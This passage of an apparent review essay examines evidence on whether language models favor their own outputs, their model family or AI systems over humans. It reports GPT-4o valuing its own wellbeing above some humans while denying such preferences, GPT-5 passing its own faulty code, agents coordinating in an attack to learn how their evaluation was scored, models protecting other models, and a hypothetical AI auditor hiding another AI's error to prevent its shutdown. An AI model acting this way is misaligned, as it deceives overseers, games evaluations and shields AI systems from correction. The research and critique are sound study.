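Żatuchin also applied the test to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 answered questions with two passages to draw on, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. The scores measure how strongly each model favored the machine-written passage. The premium was 0.148, with a *p*-value of 0.042, the lowest possible with four models.

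The two experiments measure different things. Suppose a model has learned 1932 as the year a bridge opened. Asked to write a passage about the bridge, it will include that date. If it later has to choose between this passage and a retrieved one that gives 1934, it may choose its own because the date matches what it learned, and the passage's style might have nothing to do with the choice. In the product experiment, both descriptions drew on the same facts, so there was much less room for factual differences to affect the choice.

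Żatuchin also allowed for a family effect in Tan and colleagues' data and found that models favored passages by related models (0.163) almost as much as their own (0.203). Related models learn from similar data and probably share many beliefs, so this result fits the same explanation.

### Whether models recognize their own writing

Loyalty to one's own text requires some ability to recognize it. The best-known evidence of this comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and one by another model or a person, and asked which the model had written and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, and the other two also beat the 50% expected by chance.

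Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time, and the better a model had become at recognition, the more it preferred its own summaries. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels. The researchers present this as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognize it.

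The training may have created part of this link. It taught a model to answer "1" or "2" according to which summary was its own, and the question about quality called for the same kind of answer. A model could have kept picking its own summary without judging it better. Panickssery and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not control for the quality of the summaries, and that a preference for better ones would be justified.

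Newer models don't reliably recognize their own writing when they see one text at a time. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write short essays, stories and explanations. Each model then read all the texts and said whether it had written each one. The models were right an average of 82% of the time on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, since other models wrote all but a tenth of the texts.

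When the models had to name the author from a list of ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as chance. They attributed at least 94% of the texts to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of them. Their written reasoning often linked good prose with GPT and Claude. In one case, GPT-5 wrote that GPT-5 could not be the author because it had not been released.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because comparing two summaries is easier than judging one text alone. Panickssery and colleagues also found much weaker recognition when they showed one summary at a time, and only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart. A model might also react to signs of its own style without identifying the author. But loyalty that depends on knowing the author is unlikely if most models can't recognize their own work.

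Pombal and colleagues offer the best recent evidence for loyalty. They asked each judge model whether it had written each answer. On programming tasks, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own answers that it recognized and 0.72 for those it didn't. Loyalty would predict this difference, but if models associate good work with themselves, a judge could also claim an answer as its own because it overrates it. The difference was also much smaller for simple instructions (1.16 and 1.09).

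### Better answers and shared mistakes

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason? (2025)* used tasks with verifiable answers and found that stronger models favored their own answers more, but mostly when those answers were better. Models still favored their own answers without justification on tasks they had done badly.

A model that can't solve a question may also be unable to judge the answers to it, so choosing its own wrong answer doesn't necessarily show self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being the better choice, and gave other models' wrong answers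 7.6 points more. Its apparent self-preference therefore came from difficulty judging the answers. Only about half of the earlier findings that the researchers rechecked remained statistically significant. Some self-preference remained, such as 22.9 points in Gemma 2 9B on general requests.

Some of the remaining preference may come from shared mistakes. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed programs as those of unrelated models. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in most groups of answers that were about equally hard to judge. A programmer who misreads a task will often miss the resulting error when checking the program, and a model may do the same. That would make GPT-5 a poor judge of its own code even if it had no loyalty or taste in prose.

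Self-preference also varies too much between models to be a general form of loyalty. The two Llama 4 models rated their own medical answers more harshly than others'. Żatuchin reports that when *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges (2026)* compared answers of equal quality, eight of 20 judges favored their own and nine favored the alternative. He also cites *Beyond the Surface (2025)*, which found that rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Authorship had not changed, so that part of the preference must have depended on style.

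### Models from the same family

Some models favor text from other models in their family even when their own text isn't an option. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Models from each family judged answers from all four families, but no model judged its own text.

Awuni and colleagues show that a common way of measuring family bias confuses bias with answer quality. It compares how much a judge favors its own family's answers with how much it favors other families' answers. By this measure, Qwen appears to have a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The researchers instead compared how much different judges favored the same family's answers, which removes the difference in quality for the same reason that Żatuchin's generator effect does. The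 bias was then 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Adding independent human ratings of quality to the analysis did not reduce the bias.

Żatuchin cites another study with family effects of 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Gemma models, so the known effects range from roughly 3 to 12 points. His own analysis found none, but it had only one pair of related models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it could not have settled whether such effects exist.

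A judge's preference for its own model family could reflect group loyalty, but it could also reflect taste, because models from the same family write alike. In Awuni and colleagues' data, answers from a judge's own family were more familiar to it, with a typical perplexity of about 2 compared with about 4 for other families. When the researchers added familiarity to their analysis, the family effect shrank by 61%, though they caution that this doesn't prove familiarity was the cause. The remaining 39% isn't necessarily loyalty either, since they measured familiarity using only the first 400 characters of each answer and would have missed any later in the text. Taste therefore explains the family effects at least as well as loyalty does, and there is more direct evidence for it.

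### How a shared taste can harm people

A taste shared by many models can do more damage than one model's loyalty to its own text. Suppose a shop's human-written product description competes with one by GPT-4, and customers rely equally on five AI assistants. If only the GPT-4 assistant favored GPT-4's text, choosing it 89% of the time, while the other four were neutral, the human-written description would still win about 42% of the time. If all five favored GPT-4's text that strongly, as they did on average in the product experiment, the human-written description would win 11% of the time, and customers could not avoid the bias by switching assistants.

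Different AI companies' models may share a taste because they learn from much of the same text. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes (2025)* warns that overlapping training data may preserve a bias even when the judge comes from a different model family. Newer systems also seem to agree widely. Żatuchin cites a study in which Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of the rules describing which web content they prefer.

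This also limits a common remedy for biased judges, letting several models vote. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five families usually showed less self-preference than its members did alone, since each member's preference for its own answers affects only one vote. But voting can't remove a preference that all the members share, so a panel that picks job applicants could treat every AI company's models fairly and still reject people who write their own letters.

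Xion and Nejdl warn of a feedback loop in which search models learn from a web with more and more machine-written text, and rank human writing lower as a result. Training on human text can counteract this, but not reliably. It made Contriever rank the human version first almost three times as often as the machine-written one for general questions, but Contriever still preferred the machine-written version for scientific claims.

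## Whether models favor AI systems when told who is AI and who is human

A model may prefer machine-written prose without identifying it as machine-written. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by labeling each party as AI or human, or by naming the model that produced each output. If models treat AI systems as their own group, they should then favor those labeled as AI.

### Dividing points between agents and humans

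The experiment closest to Tajfel's is in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, the allocation study by Wang and colleagues. It used 64 agents, all copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the first version, the researchers split the agents at random into two equal groups. In the second, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, although no humans took part.

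On each trial, an agent divided points between two recipients by picking one of 13 columns in a payoff matrix. Column 7 treated both recipients alike. When one recipient came from each group, lower columns favored the agent's own group and higher columns favored the other. The researchers used three trade-offs, which differ in how much the other group loses for each point that the agent's own group gains:

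| Trade-off | Column 1: own group | Column 1: other group | Column 7: each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double penalty | 12 | −21 | 0 |
| Equal penalty | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Half penalty | 19 | −14 | −2 |

These are the average columns that agents chose. The pairs from the agent's own group serve as a baseline, because favoritism can't affect them:

| Trade-off | Other group is AI: one recipient from each group | Other group is AI: both from own group | Other group is human: one recipient from each group | Other group is human: both from own group |
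|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double penalty | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.70 |
| Equal penalty | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.72 | 6.91 |
| Half penalty | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.95 | 7.05 |

When all the agents were AI, they favored their own group in all three trade-offs, even under the double penalty, where the two recipients' combined points in columns 4 and 5 are below zero. When the other group was human, the favoritism disappeared.

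The agent gave up nothing by making these choices, since the prompt said that it would receive no points in the trial. Chen's task, in which favoritism required a sacrifice, suggests that choices without one exaggerate the effect of a group label. The prompt also said that the agent's final outcome depended on the points others gave it, which could lead the agent to expect favors from its own group. But that expectation can't explain why the favoritism disappeared with humans, because the agent's own group could still return favors.

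In the all-AI version, favoritism grew over successive trials. Agents wrote a reflection after each trial and kept it in memory, which allows the feedback that Chen objected to.

A more basic problem with using the study to test loyalty to AI is that the prompts Wang and colleagues print never tell the agent that it is an AI. Each agent's profile described it as a pupil at a boarding school, with a name, interests and personality traits. A model playing a schoolchild has little reason to see humans as a different kind of being. The word "human" may also have led the agents to think the other side deserved real consideration, while "Group B" was just a label in a game.

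Wang and colleagues think that models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which holds back a bias absorbed from human text. In a further experiment, the favoritism returned when manipulation led agents to doubt that the other group was human. Wang and colleagues conclude that the norm is fragile. This is a fair warning, because a real person would lose points if an agent mistook them for a program. But an agent that makes this mistake treats the other group as it would any other group of agents, so it isn't biased against humans as such.

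A better test would tell the agents that they are AI and assign group labels independently of who is AI and who is human. For example, an agent in Group A could divide points between an AI and a human, both in Group B. An agent that favors AI systems should give the AI more points, even though neither recipient is in its group.

### Human and AI labels on the same work

Experiments that label texts as human or AI come closer to testing whether models favor AI, because the judging model isn't on either side of an invented contest. In the style-matching experiment by Haverals and Martin, models compared the same passages by Queneau and GPT-4 under different labels. Without labels, the models had no clear preference. They chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time when it was correctly labeled as AI and 64.1% of the time when the researchers swapped the labels and called it human, a difference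 of 34.3 percentage points.

The original labels named Queneau, so his fame could have contributed to the effect. But the effects were similar in size with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even with "an award-winning AI" and "a human". In the second experiment, with texts by 14 models, the shift was 25.8 points. People show a milder form of this bias (13.7 points in the first experiment), and *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) found it in people even when the labels were swapped.

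This is the strongest evidence against the third view. If models favored AI authors, they should have chosen GPT-4's text more often once told who wrote it, but they chose it less often. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned a human prejudice against machine creativity, partly from the human preferences that developers use to tune them. Models could show this bias without counting themselves as human. A model may have learned that people consider machine writing dull, and use the label as a clue to quality.

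If so, the AI label should do less harm in tasks where machines have a better reputation. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) covers such tasks. In its first part, eight models from 2024 or earlier rated how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm on a scale from 1 to 100. They did this for 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. Every model trusted the human experts more on average, by 5 to 31 points.

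In the second part, the models saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the models had to bet on which would do better next time. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always bet on the more accurate predictor would have chosen each equally often. Instead, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance. When the task was to diagnose heart disease, they bet on the algorithm 52.8% of the time and on the human 34.6%.

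The same models rated humans as more trustworthy but bet on algorithms, so neither result shows consistent favoritism toward either group. When the researchers repeated both parts in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models, the average difference in trust was close to zero, although the models rated the algorithm higher more often than before. Their bets mostly followed the evidence. They still preferred algorithms, but the preference was smaller and only borderline statistically significant.

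An algorithm that diagnoses heart disease is also only distantly related to a chatbot. In the first part, the researchers tried calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" (LLM stands for large language model), and the 2024 models trusted it less than when it was called just an "algorithm". If the models favored their own kind, they should have trusted it more.

### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

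A model might favor itself without favoring AI systems in general. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated these two biases with a task in which the models write no prose. They gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a list of 200 ready-made story elements, each a one-sentence description of an event, style, character or setting. Each model picked the 20 elements it judged most useful for a story and did this 30 times, producing 300 sets in total.

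A simple program was right 50.7% of the time when identifying which of the ten models had picked a set of sentences, compared with 10% by chance. But all the sets came from the same stock of sentences, so no model could favor its own writing style.

All ten models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing who had picked them. Seven gave their own sets higher average scores, mostly because some models picked better sets, which other judges also scored highly. No self-preference remained after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly every set the same scores. This also counts against familiarity as a general explanation of self-preference, because a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it.

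In the second experiment, the researchers labeled each set "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. They used pairs of sets that the judge had previously scored about equally. The judge gave sets labeled as its own an average of about 4.9 and sets labeled as another model's about 4.5, and it made almost no difference who had really picked them.

Compared with their scores for unlabeled sets, eight of the ten judges gave lower scores to sets labeled as another model's, and eight gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own. Six did both. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores, while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them.

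A judge that favored AI systems as a group would have no reason to mark a set down after learning that another language model had picked it, unless it had assumed the set was its own. The judges showed no sign of recognizing their own sets. But no set was labeled as human work, so the results do not rule out that a judge ranks itself first, other models second and people third.

The boost for "your own selection" may also have explanations other than loyalty. The original task was to pick the most useful elements, so telling a judge that it picked these 20 gives it some evidence that it once judged them useful. The judge may also be role-playing an author who defends a choice.

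Chae and colleagues repeated the labeled experiment with research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten to even out their style. The "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Favoritism should raise scores on every criterion, so these results look more like a stereotype of one's own ideas as exciting but hard to carry out.

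The labels in both experiments name no model, which is sensible because a model's name can affect scores. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model was judging. This made Claude seem to favor itself and Gemini seem self-critical, although both may have been responding to the same reputations. Another study they cite found that judges ranked work labeled as an expert's first, then a human's, then a language model's, with work of unknown origin last. A name's effect can also depend on the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that Claude scored one document 0.77 points higher when it carried a rival's name.

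### Model families as groups

Reputation matters less when agents have nothing to judge. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents play two games. The agents ran on up to five families of open models, such as Gemma and Qwen. In Leader Election, every agent votes in each round, and the group succeeds when at least 75% vote for the same candidate. In Exclusion, agents vote to remove each other until only a few are left. All agents share the same goal, no agent gains by helping its own family, and it makes no difference who wins.

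After each vote, an agent sends its choice and a short message to two others. The researchers recorded how often the recipients voted the same way in the next round. They used this to identify clusters of agents, then compared the clusters with the families. Their measure is close to 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the families and 1 if the two match perfectly.

The researchers varied only the labels that agents could see. Some groups saw no labels, some saw everyone's true family, and some saw shuffled labels, so that a Qwen model might hear that it was a Gemma model. They also replaced the family names with colors such as teal and coral. These are the results for 12 agents from four equally large families:

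| Game and labels | No labels | True labels | Shuffled labels: match with the labels | Shuffled labels: match with the true families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, family names | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Exclusion, family names | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Exclusion, colors | – | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.01 |

Agents split along the visible labels in all 24 experiments that showed family names, whether true or shuffled, and in none of the 12 that showed no labels. The true families had almost no influence. A Qwen model told that it is a Gemma model sides with the agents labeled Gemma, whatever models they really are. Color labels also produced the split, so the effect doesn't depend on information about the companies behind the names.

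Del Giudice and colleagues also checked whether agents were responding to a familiar writing style. Agents found messages from truly related models slightly easier to predict, with or without labels, but their willingness to adopt another agent's vote depended on the labels.

This fits the role view well and is hard to reconcile with an existing loyalty to relatives. But the splits may reflect a failed attempt to coordinate rather than group favoritism in Tajfel's sense. An agent that has to vote for one of 12 equally good candidates needs some way to choose, and a label provides one. If the agents labeled Gemma settle on a Gemma candidate and those labeled Qwen on a Qwen candidate, the vote deadlocks, even if every agent is only trying to agree quickly. The games can't distinguish failed coordination from a preference for one's own side.

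Labels made the groups slower and less accurate. Groups that saw true family names took about 1.4 times as many rounds to elect a leader. When agents had to answer difficult science questions and submit the elected leader's answer, labeled groups were right about 10% less often than unlabeled ones. None of the groups included humans, so the study can't show how agents would treat people. But it does show that the fact that all the agents were AI didn't stop labels from dividing them.

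### Putting a price on AI and human wellbeing

The best-known evidence that a model values AI systems above people comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, rather than giving them a task, and allowed only "A" or "B". They asked about many pairs in both orders, then assigned each outcome a numerical utility so that differences in utility predicted how consistently the model chose one outcome over another.

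To compare, say, human and AI wellbeing, they varied the amount of each. For each kind of good $X$, they fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $a_X$ is how strongly the model responds to the amount and $b_X$ is the utility of a single unit. The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of amounts at which their utilities are equal. If two goods $X$ and $Y$ have the same $a$, one unit of $X$ is worth

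$$e^{(b_X - b_Y)/a}$$

units of $Y$.

By this method, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. It also valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues describe the model's preference for its own wellbeing as a degree of selfishness, and note that the same model may deny these preferences when asked directly.

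Large exchange rates need careful interpretation because, under this formula, a slight preference can produce them when $a$ is small. For example, if $b_X$ exceeds $b_Y$ by 0.5, one unit of $X$ is worth about 1.6 units of $Y$ when $a$ is 1 and about 12 when $a$ is 0.2. The preference is the same in both cases, but the second model is less sensitive to amounts. A model that reacted mainly to the names in the question and hardly to the numbers would therefore seem to accept shocking trades.

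Forcing a choice adds to this problem because a model that values two lives equally cannot answer that way, so any slight tendency toward one answer becomes part of its "values". Asking each question in both orders cancels a preference for the letter A, but not a reaction to a particular word. The researchers measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of life in full health, and it is unclear what that would mean for an AI.

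Mazeika and colleagues offer good evidence that such answers are not just noise. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest almost never preferred outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. These results show that the preferences have some structure, but not that a model would sacrifice human welfare for an AI's if its decision had real effects.

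A model that values an AI above "some humans" doesn't necessarily value AI above humanity. The comparisons included specific people, and a model may rank an AI above a person it has learned to disapprove of. Self-interest also differs from loyalty to a group. The paper's closest measure of loyalty concerns outcomes in which an AI spreads copies of itself or of similar systems. Models' utilities for these outcomes rose moderately with the copies' similarity and spread. The researchers call this work preliminary, and it doesn't compare the spread of copies with human interests.

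GPT-4o is now an old model, and the result seems to conflict with the allocation experiment, in which the smaller GPT-4o mini treated humans and its own group alike. Both results can be true because the two studies tested different things, but neither could have been predicted from the other.

### What developers ask for

Developers train models to see the divide between humans and AIs in particular ways. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude need not see humans and AIs as two opposing camps. It notes that people made Claude and that the record of human civilization shaped the model. It also asks Claude not to help other AI systems, including copies of itself, behave unsafely.

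OpenAI's Model Spec addresses a model's goals more than its sense of belonging. It prohibits models from pursuing aims such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown for their own sake. A model could follow this rule and still favor AI systems in small ways, such as trusting an AI's answer over a doctor's, because such favoritism involves no goal of the model's own.

These documents describe what the companies want and don't show that they have achieved it. The documents also make the experiments harder to interpret, because a model that treats people and AI systems equally when the prompt says who is who may be following its training on that kind of question. It could behave differently when the divide is less obvious.

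### Cooperation without loyalty

AI agents can cooperate without group loyalty, although how well they often work together can look like solidarity. In Del Giudice and colleagues' games, the groups without labels cooperated best, succeeding 96% of the time compared with 81% for labeled groups. The agents in the unlabeled groups saw no group to be loyal to and cooperated because the prompt gave them all the same goal.

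Several other causes can produce cooperation without loyalty. Copies of one model tend to form the same plan when given the same instructions. Agents may copy what others have done, as in Chen's societies, or return favors. An agent may also help another because it needs help itself.

Del Giudice and colleagues mention the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which roughly 700 of about 1,200 independently launched agents organized themselves on a shared message board. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored. Each agent had a reason to do that regardless of the others. The attack shows that cooperation among agents can do serious harm, whether or not they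 care about each other.

Reports in 2026 described models protecting other models. This behavior looks more like loyalty, but a model might protect a person or a valuable file in the same way.

To separate loyalty from these other causes, an experiment needs a task that conflicts with helping an AI, and a human in the same position for comparison. Suppose an AI agent auditing a company's accounts finds a serious error by another AI agent, and the company will shut that agent down if it learns of the error. If the auditor hides the error, it may be loyal or just lenient. The researchers would then repeat the test with a human bookkeeper who will lose their job over the same error. An auditor that reports the bookkeeper but hides the AI agent's error is favoring AI, though the researchers would still have to check that it doesn't simply consider a shutdown worse than a dismissal.
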